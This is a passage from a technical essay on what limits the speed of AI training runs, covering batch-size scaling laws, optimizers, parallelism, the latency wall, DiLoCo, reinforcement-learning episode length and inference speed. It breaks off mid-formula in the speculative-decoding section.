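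The constant in Zhang and colleagues' law needs some care. Bergsma and colleagues quote it as 22.91 × D^0.47, with both the batch and the data in tokens, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same version. But the constant matches the original paper's other laws only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. With D = 20N, it then becomes 93.7 × N^0.47, almost exactly the published 93.20 × N^0.47. Converted consistently into tokens, the law is

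B* ≈ 17.8 × D^0.47,

which is 22% lower than the version in the later papers.

The exponent matters more than the constant. If the batch grows as D^0.47, the number of updates grows as D/D^0.47 = D^0.53, so training on 100 times as much data takes about 11 times as many updates. The table below applies the converted law to the model sizes and data from the previous section, and includes the 20% extra data that training at the critical batch size requires.

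| Parameters | Tokens | Critical batch (tokens) | Updates at that batch | Updates with batches of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 million | 19,000 | 6,700 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 3.7 million | 67,000 | 68,000 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 9.4 million | 190,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 32 million | 780,000 | 7.1 million |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 97 million | 2.7 million | 72 million |

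At one second per update, the ten-trillion-parameter run would take 31 days instead of 2.3 years. The lower rows extrapolate very far, since Zhang and colleagues' largest runs used only about 25 billion tokens. For V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, the law gives a critical batch of about 40 million tokens. DeepSeek's largest batches were more than twice that size, although V4-Pro is a mixture of experts and the law comes from small dense models.

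The number of updates grows much more slowly than the data, but much faster than Kaplan and colleagues predicted in 2020, when they expected it to stay nearly constant. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute (C) grows as the square of the data, so the number of updates grows as about C^0.27. Training with a billion times more compute would need roughly 240 times as many updates.

Training a small model on more data also takes less time than it first appears. Halving the model's size at the same compute doubles the data, but with a batch at the critical size the number of updates rises by only about 44%, and each update passes through a smaller model. Bergsma and colleagues find that, for this reason, small models trained well past 20 tokens per parameter can offer the best balance of training speed and compute.

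### Rival laws for the batch size

Many researchers instead look for the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. This optimal size is usually smaller than the critical batch size, because a developer in a hurry will accept some waste to use a larger batch. Very small batches do worse in practice than moderate ones, although on the 2018 curve the optimal batch would be a single example. The optimal size also grows with the amount of data.

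Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, put batch size and updates into the loss formula separately. With M for the batch size in tokens and K for the number of updates, the proposed law is

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ,

where L₀, a, b, c and the exponents are constants fitted to training runs. More updates shrink only the last term and larger batches only the one before it, so neither can fully replace the other. Reaching a given loss requires both a minimum number of updates and a minimum batch size. For a fixed amount of data D = MK, the best batch size grows as D^(γ/(β+γ)).

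Schaipp fitted the law to 246 results from an earlier project by Li and colleagues and obtained an exponent of 0.566. Li and colleagues had found 0.571 by looking directly for the best batch at each amount of data. Other groups' exponents differ considerably, as Schaipp's comparison of published laws shows. The last column here follows from the exponents:

| Fitted by | Kind of batch size | Grows with data as | Updates for 100 times the data |
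|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | optimal | D^0.383 | 17 times as many |
| Zhang and colleagues | critical | D^0.47 | 11 times |
| Schaipp | optimal | D^0.566 | 7 times |
| Li and colleagues | optimal | D^0.571 | 7 times |
| DeepSeek (2024) | optimal | D^0.688 | 4 times |

The direct method is sensitive to which runs are included. When Schaipp refitted Li and colleagues' data without the longest runs for each model size, the exponent fell from 0.584 to 0.468. The three-term law was steadier, giving 0.555 when fitted to only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, or 28% of the runs. It is less reliable for predicting the loss itself. The fit put L₀ at about zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable, and its predictions were poor for the smallest and largest amounts of data.

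The batch size also doesn't have to be very precise. Schaipp estimates that the largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of the compute is about four times the size of the smallest.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the 2018 curve fails for a schedule many developers now use, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of a run and reduces it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that, during the constant phase, small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, but large batches needed less data to reach a low one. Each target loss also had a minimum batch size, below which training would never reach it. Both this minimum and the most data-efficient batch size grew as the target loss fell.

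Part of this conflict probably comes from the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues used the same rate for every batch size when they fitted their curves, whereas McCandlish and colleagues tuned it for each. A small batch with a large, constant step keeps jumping around the low point of the loss surface, and a smaller step would reduce those jumps. Zhou and colleagues' result is still relevant to developers who hold one learning rate for trillions of tokens, because they can save both updates and data by enlarging the batch late in a run.

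### Measuring the limit during a run

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size at different points in a single training run. They used saved copies of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each copy, they trained several branches with different batch sizes, each for 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches.

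The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. It behaved similarly at both model sizes, which fits other evidence that parameter count has little effect on it. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The noise scale's derivation assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, while OLMo was trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. The simple noise scale had come within a factor of two of the critical batch size for the small language model of 2018, which was also trained with Adam, but its failure on OLMo makes it a poor guide for modern models.

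A limit that starts low and then rises suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, which is called batch warm-up. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, then for 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. They began with 1,024 documents per batch, doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens, and doubled it again after 503 billion.

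| Batch size | Updates saved | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | none | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Warm-up from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Warm-up gave the lowest training loss with 43% fewer updates, though the small batch remained slightly better on the test questions. The large batch used a quarter as many updates as the small one, and its training loss ended only 0.002 higher. The large batch may have been the best of the three for someone whose main constraint is time.

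The levelling-off is hard to reconcile with the D^0.47 law. Zhang and colleagues measured an average over whole runs, which would keep rising for a while as the plateau made up more of each run. But if the local limit stopped rising at 17 million tokens, the number of updates would eventually grow in proportion to the data. A run on 33 trillion tokens would need about 2 million updates, almost six times the estimate for V4-Pro. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their pattern would produce the growth that others found.

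### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

AdamW, the usual version of Adam, adjusts each parameter's step separately. Muon instead treats a layer's parameter matrix as a whole and changes its update so that no direction in the update dominates. SOAP and its predecessor Shampoo track how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns vary together, which gives a rough estimate of the loss's curvature.

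*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP at batches of 25 million tokens and above. One test trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. Muon with batches of 75 million tokens scored 74.0% on MMLU, against 73.4% for AdamW with batches of 25 million. The larger batch reduces the run from about 120,000 updates to about 40,000, plus some extra for the warm-up. On a model with 72 billion parameters, Muon with twice AdamW's batch size also reached a lower loss. It averaged 63.5% on coding tests, against 59.0% for AdamW, but AdamW scored higher on mathematics, with 84.0% against 80.8%.

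Only the larger-batch runs had a batch warm-up, so these comparisons do not perfectly isolate the effect of the optimizer. But Khona and colleagues report that AdamW got worse at larger batches, while Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, larger batches started behind and later overtook smaller ones, especially in longer runs.

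A mixture of experts also trains some parameters on far fewer tokens per batch than others. In the 30-billion-parameter model, each token goes to 6 of 128 experts, so an average expert processes less than 5% of the batch. With a 75-million-token batch, that is about 3.5 million tokens, while the layers shared by all tokens process the full 75 million. Critical batch sizes from dense models may therefore be a poor guide for most of the parameters in such a model.

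*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tested five optimizers on a much smaller language model, trained on 1.7 billion tokens, with separate tuning at every batch size. SOAP was best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third place, behind Shampoo and Muon. In Nvidia's larger runs, by contrast, SOAP kept a slight lead over Muon at large batches. For those runs, Khona and colleagues had modified SOAP to update its curvature estimate at every step, after the standard version became unstable, and they did not test Shampoo.

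Dang and colleagues explain the changes in ranking with a simple model of the loss surface. An optimizer that corrects for curvature takes larger steps along flat directions, which speeds up progress but also magnifies the noise there. With small batches the noise can outweigh the benefit. Large batches reduce the noise and leave fewer updates, so faster progress per update matters more.

Their other experiment found that much of the need for frequent updates came from a very small fraction of the directions in which a model's parameters can change, at least over short stretches of training. They took a model partway through training and raised its batch size 16-fold, from 128,000 tokens to 2 million. In some branches, they kept making frequent small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss surface curved most sharply. This removed between 35% and 59.5%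 of the loss added by the larger batches over the next 134 million tokens, except near the end of training, when it made no significant difference. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the added loss by at most 3%.

Dang and colleagues tested rules for adapting Muon's settings, including the learning rate, to larger batches. They tried 216 rules in language modelling and 648 in image classification. The best rule differed between the two tasks, and in language modelling it also changed with the batch size. A lab that enlarges its batches may therefore have to repeat its tuning rather than rely on a fixed rule.

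### When the data run out

Most of the laws above assume that the model sees each text only once. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied training when a developer has plenty of compute but has to reuse the same text. In the main experiments, Min trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, repeated as often as was useful, and tuned the learning rate and other settings for each batch size.

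Small batches worked better. The largest model reached its lowest loss on unseen text, 2.977, with batches of 64 sequences, or 260,000 tokens, after 20 passes through the data and about 76,000 updates. With batches of 512 sequences it reached only 3.124, after 8 passes and fewer than 4,000 updates.

The large batch failed because it overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training text that did not carry over to other text. Late in training, its loss was lower than the small batch's on the training text but higher on unseen text. Min suggests that the noise in small-batch gradients helps prevent overfitting. However, batches of 16 sequences also overfitted, because they allowed even more updates on the same data.

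McCandlish and colleagues set this possibility aside because their derivation concerns only the training loss. They cited evidence that large batches do not harm performance on new data when the settings are well tuned. Min tuned the settings and still found clear harm, but repeated the training data far more than is usual for language models.

Better training methods reduced the gap. Regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary together lowered the loss to 2.946 for batches of 64 and 3.030 for batches of 512. Larger collections of text also favoured larger batches. Min also tried adding artificial noise to large-batch gradients, but neither this nor several related methods consistently helped.

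With scarce data, the best batch size depends on the deadline. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had time for only 8,000 updates, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss. When it had time for 32,000, a small batch on 16 chips did better than the larger batch on more chips. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Getting close to the lowest possible loss would take 214 passes over the data and 340 million updates, or 22.6 years at 2.1 seconds per update. Min calls these numbers illustrative because they lie far beyond the measured range. The run would use only 6,144 chips, fewer than large labs already have.

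## The shortest time one update can take

Once batches reach their largest useful size, a training run can be shortened only by making each update faster. Engineers do this by dividing the update among more chips. But the chips then have to exchange partial results, and each exchange takes some minimum time, however little data it carries.

### Four ways to divide an update

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* distinguishes four methods. In the table, activations are the numbers one layer passes to the next.

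| Method | What it splits | What the chips exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch | gradients for all parameters | once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | each matrix | partial results of a multiplication | after every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | the stack of layers | activations | wherever one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin |
| Expert parallelism | the experts in a layer | activations of the tokens sent to each expert | in every layer that has experts |

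In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a share of the batch. They run the forward and backward passes independently, then average their gradients through an all-reduce, an operation that adds up corresponding numbers from all participants and gives each of them the total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that each participant must receive about two numbers for every number in the total, however many take part. Each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore receives about 140 billion numbers per update.

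Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every matrix, which shortens each multiplication. But the chips have to combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start, so developers mostly limit this method to chips connected by very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own layers. If the whole batch moved through together, only one stage would be working at any moment. Engineers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the p stages, which leaves each stage idle for a fraction

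(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

of the time. Eight stages would stand idle 88% of the time with one microbatch, but only 18% with 32. A newer schedule removes even this. The layer below needs only the gradient with respect to a layer's input, so a chip can postpone the gradients for its own parameters until it would otherwise have nothing to do. Pipelining raises throughput, but each microbatch still has to pass through all the layers in order.

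Expert parallelism applies only to mixtures of experts. It puts different experts on different chips, and the router determines which chips receive each token's activations.

Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. Combining the methods limits the traffic, because each method's traffic depends on how many ways that method splits the work, while the number of chips is the product of all the splits. In a simplified calculation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the way to use 16 times as many chips with the least traffic is to double the data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple the tensor parallelism.

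### Why data movement overtakes arithmetic

Multiplying two d × d matrices takes d³ multiplications, each followed by an addition, but moves only about 3d² numbers, because the chip reads two matrices and writes one. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data moved only to a quarter. If the work is split into small enough matrices, a chip spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

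On Nvidia's H100, the chip that most large clusters used in 2024, this happens when d falls below about 900. The H100 can do roughly 299 multiply-adds in 8-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, and d³/3d², or d/3, equals 299 when d is about 900. Links between chips are slower than this memory, so they require even larger pieces.

Bigger training runs have to divide the work of each update more finely among chips. A model twice as large needs four times as many chips to finish in the same time, but with a fixed batch size the arithmetic in one update only doubles, so each chip does half as much work per update.

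Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. In simulated three-month runs of dense models on H100s, utilisation dropped below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with about 15 trillion parameters. The older A100 could stay efficient in somewhat larger runs, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and links.

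This limit is soft, because a developer with enough money can keep adding chips past the threshold and still increase throughput. Utilisation then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips still provide about five times the throughput.

### The latency wall

Latency sets a harder limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 20N/B updates. To finish within a time t_train, each update can take at most

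t_train·B/(20N).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each layer as two matrix multiplications in a row. The forward pass does both, and the backward pass needs two more to carry the gradient down, which makes four consecutive multiplications per layer. (Chips can compute the gradients for the parameters alongside these.) If each multiplication, with the exchange that follows it, takes at least t_latency, a model with n_layer layers can finish on time only if

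4·n_layer·t_latency ≤ t_train·B/(20N).

Solving for N gives

N ≤ t_train·B/(80·n_layer·t_latency).

The formula does not include the number of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds for t_latency. They found that even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and they added a similar amount for the network. With 120 layers, an update takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion such updates fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each, the model can train on 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 365 trillion parameters. Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion, which corresponds to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

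Since compute is 120N² at this ratio of data to parameters, the limit on compute is

C ≤ (3/160) × (t_train·B/(n_layer·t_latency))².

A batch ten times as large therefore allows a hundred times the compute, as does a tenfold cut in latency or depth.

Completing an update in the minimum time would leave most chips idle. The efficient pipeline schedule takes about three times as long, so even with unlimited bandwidth, latency would start to reduce utilisation once a training run reached about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the wall.

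Latency hardly affects current runs, because a single matrix multiplication in a large model typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. At 4.3 milliseconds per update, the 350,000 updates estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 25 minutes, and the 72 million updates of the ten-trillion-parameter model would take less than four days. Latency alone would not prevent the three-hour V4-Pro run on a million B200 chips, but the bandwidth limits would probably keep the chips from running efficiently.

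Exchanges on real networks often take longer than a few microseconds. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), which describes training the open model Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer, reports that the fixed delays of many small exchanges added up and slowed training even where bandwidth was sufficient. The engineers merged the small exchanges into larger ones and, with other fixes, kept about 80% of the ideal speedup on 4,096 chips. *X-MoE* (2025) timed the exchanges that expert parallelism needs, using the American supercomputer Frontier. The time per exchange was stable from 32 to 256 chips but rose sharply beyond that, and some exchanges on 512 or 1,024 chips took over half a second. The likely cause was congestion between racks, which a better network could reduce.

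### How the limit depends on its assumptions

The calculation holds depth at 120 layers and batch size at 4 million tokens, but developers usually increase both as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a rule to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla study:

n_layer ≈ 3.67 × (N/10⁶)^0.27.

By this rule, 120 layers would suit a model of about 400 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at the wall. The table below combines the inequality with this rule and two of the batch-size findings from the previous section: the plateau at 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues observed, and the D^0.47 law of Zhang and colleagues.

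| Batch size | Layers | Parameters at the wall | Compute at the wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 120 | 365 trillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| 40 million tokens | 120 | 3,650 trillion | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 4 million tokens | by the rule, 509 | 86 trillion | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| 17 million tokens | by the rule, 693 | 270 trillion | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| growing as D^0.47 | by the rule, about 2,100 | 16,000 trillion | 3 × 10³⁴ |

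The last row requires batches of 3 billion tokens, far larger than anyone has tested. But the spread across the rows shows that the wall's position depends mainly on how far batches can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch size grows fairly slowly, as N^(1/3), which roughly cancels the growth in depth. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' law in the full simulator instead, utilisation started to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸.

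The compute limit also depends on the assumption of 20 tokens per parameter. Latency limits the number of updates, and so the amount of data, whatever the size of the model. Training a smaller model on the same data uses less compute, so the limit falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises. At V4-Pro's 673 tokens per active parameter, it drops from 1.6 × 10³¹ to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. V4-Pro's largest batches, at 94.4 million tokens, would more than offset this drop, raising the limit to 2.6 × 10³² FLOP. Training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would also raise the limit, but the model would then learn less from the same compute.

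Training data may run out before latency limits training. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available for training by 2030. A run at the original latency wall needs about 7,300 trillion.

### How close current runs are

Grok 4's training run used about a fortieth of the soft limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at which utilisation was expected to fall. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that the largest models will use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. These are guesses based on the supply of chips and power. If they are right, frontier runs would reach the soft limit in 2028, but the wall would still be nearly a hundred times the compute of the largest runs in 2031. If compute grew fivefold a year from the 2026 estimate, it would reach the wall in about 2032.

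Available hardware gives a similar estimate of the distance to the soft limit. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a quarter of the soft limit. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected electric power to limit training first, followed by the supply of chips.

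Interconnects have also changed since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis, in which Nvidia's fastest links joined only eight chips. A pod of Google's TPUv7 (a group of chips with fast links between them) has 9,216 chips, according to a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*. Larger groups leave more room for tensor parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the best specialised interconnects of 2024 could already raise the efficient limit to around 10³⁰ FLOP, so 2 × 10²⁸ is probably too low for the best clusters of 2026. But larger pods do little to move the wall, because connecting more chips does not make each message arrive sooner.

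### Lower latency and shallower models

Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017, according to Epoch AI. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction may be the most that anything like current technology can achieve. That would cut the time for a multiplication and its exchange to 0.9 microseconds, only a few times longer than a chip takes to read from its own main memory. It would also raise the wall a hundredfold.

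A wider, shallower model has fewer layers to compute in sequence. The number of parameters in a layer grows as the square of its width, so a model with a quarter of the layers needs only twice the width to keep the same number of parameters. Tensor parallelism can also split wider matrices across more devices. In the table above, holding a model at 120 layers instead of about 500 raises the compute limit 18-fold.

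It is unclear how much this would reduce performance. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their models had the best depth, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the balance between depth and width. Epoch AI considers larger batches a more plausible way past the wall.

### Synchronising less often

The derivation also assumes that every update uses gradients from the whole batch. DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, relaxes this assumption. It trains M copies of a model, perhaps in different data centres, and lets their weights diverge for a while before combining them.

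All copies start from the same parameters, θ_old. Each trains on its own share of the data for H ordinary updates, called inner steps, usually with AdamW. The program then measures how far each copy θ_m has moved and averages the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_old. All copies receive the result and begin another H steps. If this outer optimizer just subtracted Δ, the new parameters would be the average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which adds part of the previous changes to each new one.

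Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training at 20 tokens per parameter, with DiLoCo combining its copies of the model every 30 steps. They tuned each method separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters and used the trends to choose settings for the two largest models. The percentages show how much DiLoCo raised or lowered the loss on unseen text relative to data-parallel training.

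| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Under the study's scaling law, a 0.3% higher loss would correspond to making an ordinary model about 3% smaller, and a 1.1% higher loss to making it about 11% smaller. The increase in loss shrank as models grew, although with four copies it stopped shrinking in the largest runs.

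Part of DiLoCo's good results comes from the outer optimizer rather than from infrequent synchronisation. A single copy of the model, with the same outer step applied every 30 updates, also beat ordinary training, reaching a loss of 2.086 at 10 billion parameters. Two copies reached the same loss, while four did 0.5% worse.

In simulations by Charles and colleagues of a model like Llama 3.1-405B, keeping chips computing half the time required a link speed of 126.5 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 2 gigabits per second with DiLoCo using 100 steps between exchanges. Longer intervals raised the loss, though less for larger models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the higher loss to the copies drifting further apart, which makes their average change less similar to a fully synchronised update.

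DiLoCo does not remove the latency wall, because each copy still makes its inner updates one after another, and each update still requires computation through every layer. At the same total batch size, the chain of steps is just as long, although most steps no longer require an exchange between distant machines.

Larger batches account for most of the reduction in serial time. Charles and colleagues' fitted laws imply that, for a 10-billion-parameter model, the best total batch size is about 3.2 times that of ordinary training with two copies and 4.6 times with four. The two-copy run therefore needs less than a third as many successive updates. If the same ratio held near the wall, it would allow about ten times the compute.

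### Training without waiting for every copy

In the original DiLoCo, all copies have to wait for the slowest one at each exchange, and a broken chip can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) removed this wait. Each copy trains continuously on its own chips. At every step, a central program collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the copies that are ready, merges their versions with more weight on copies that have processed more tokens, and sends back the result.

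This matters most in very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The team simulated such failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using only thousands of real chips. Ordinary training, set up to continue without the broken parts, spent 58% of its time on useful work. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight copies spent 88%, enough to finish in about two thirds of the time. Ordinary training and Decoupled DiLoCo produced models that performed about equally well, averaging 69.7 and 69.8 on text tests and 59.4 and 58.6 on image tests.

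That run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so the reduction in quality at frontier scale remains uncertain.

The method can also use chips that are available only part of the time. In another test, the team quadrupled the number of copies for half of the training work. The run took 62% as long as it did without the extra chips, almost exactly what perfect scaling would give, while ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80% as long.

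Waiting for other copies still has some value. On a mix of faster and slower chips, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 54.4 on text and 37.6 on images when every exchange included all eight copies, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When the central program went ahead as soon as one copy was ready, the chips lost no working time, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. When it waited briefly for more copies while all of them kept training, the scores rose to 55.3 and 37.0, and the chips still lost no working time.

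## The shortest time one episode can take

Each episode is a sequence of steps, even when many episodes run in parallel. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, and when it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs its code, it usually needs the result before it can continue.

An episode with n output tokens therefore takes

T_episode = n × t_token + T_env,

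where t_token is the time per token and T_env is the time spent waiting for tools, experiments and people. Only the tokens that the model writes count towards n, since it processes those of a prompt in parallel, as *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) explains.

### A million tokens in a 90-day run

At 100 tokens per second, an episode of a million output tokens takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If every update has to wait for a fresh episode of that length, a 90-day run fits about 780 updates, even if scoring and updating take no time. At 1,000 tokens per second, the episode takes 17 minutes and the run fits about 7,800 updates.

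If each episode also includes a 24-hour experiment, the run has room for 81 updates at the lower speed and 89 at the higher one.

Episodes may become much longer than this. The Interconnects newsletter post *What comes next with reinforcement learning* estimated that the training methods of its time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and that the tasks people hoped to train on next would use 1 million to 100 million. An episode of 100 million tokens takes eleven and a half days at 100 tokens per second, which leaves room for seven updates.

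### What sets the time per token

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for a dense model on one chip as

t_token = max(pN/M, 2Nb/C).

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, M the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of streams (separate texts) the chip generates at once, and C the chip's speed in FLOP per second. The first term is the time to read the parameters from memory, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. A chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

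Nvidia's H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The arithmetic for one token in a single stream takes 0.07 milliseconds. Because the parameters must be read for each token, a single stream gets at most 47 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

Running a second stream adds almost no time, because both streams use the same parameters as they arrive from memory. The arithmetic for about 300 streams fits into the 21 milliseconds it takes to read the parameters, so total throughput can rise from 47 to about 14,000 tokens per second, but each stream still produces only 47. Beyond about 300 streams, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and every stream slows down.

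Dividing bandwidth by model size also works for small devices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a maximum of 19 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on a phone, which is in the range that current flagship phones achieve.

In practice, extra streams slow each other down somewhat, because each has its own KV cache, which holds the intermediate results that attention needs for every earlier token. The chip has to read these caches as well as the parameters, so each added stream increases the amount it must read. By Erdil's formula, the cache for 100,000 tokens of context in Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 33 gigabytes, nearly half as much as the model's parameters at one byte each.

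In a mixture of experts, a single stream reads only the experts its token uses, but a batch of streams reads more because their tokens use different experts. If a model has s times as many experts as each token uses and the router picks them at random, a batch of b tokens, one from each stream, uses on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ of the experts. With s = 32, this fraction is 3% for one stream, 64% for 32 streams and 96% for 100 streams.

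Storing each parameter in fewer bits proportionally reduces the time it takes to read them. The drawback in reinforcement learning is that the lower-precision model generating the episodes no longer has quite the same probabilities as the model being trained, as *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out.

### Splitting one stream over many chips

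Tensor parallelism shortens the reading time but adds exchanges between chips. In a simplified model, Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, each among roughly √G of the G chips. With L layers and a delay h for a message between neighbouring chips, the time per token is

t_token = 8Lh(√G − 1) + pN/(GM).

More chips shrink the second term and enlarge the first. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, two bytes per parameter and a delay of one microsecond, the formula gives:

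| H100 chips | Tokens per second for one stream |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47 |
| 8 | 155 |
| 26 | 234 |
| 100 | 162 |

The best number of chips is 26, and a hundred are barely faster than eight. At the best number of chips, halving the message delay makes a large model about 59% faster, while doubling the memory bandwidth makes it only about 26% faster. As in training, depth matters more than width. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, while doubling the width of each layer increases it by about 59%.

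Very fast streams use chips inefficiently. A fuller version of Erdil's model includes the time to start each calculation and assumes speculative decoding, a technique described below. It gives DeepSeek-V3 a top speed of 215 tokens per second, with 14 H100s serving a single stream. In a more efficient arrangement, 54 chips serve 247 streams at 116 tokens per second each. This roughly halves the speed of each stream but produces about 35 times as many tokens per chip each second.

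Providers sell this trade-off to customers. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the price.

### Drafting tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. The check takes little longer than generating one token, because the chip still reads the large model's parameters only once.

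Suppose the large model assigns probability p to a drafted token and the small model assigned it probability q. The program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

The output then has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. A given token appears through acceptance with probability q × min(1, p/q), which is min(p, q). It appears as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), because the sum of these differences over all tokens equals the total chance of a rejection. The two probabilities add up to p, the large model's probability for that token.

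If every drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a)

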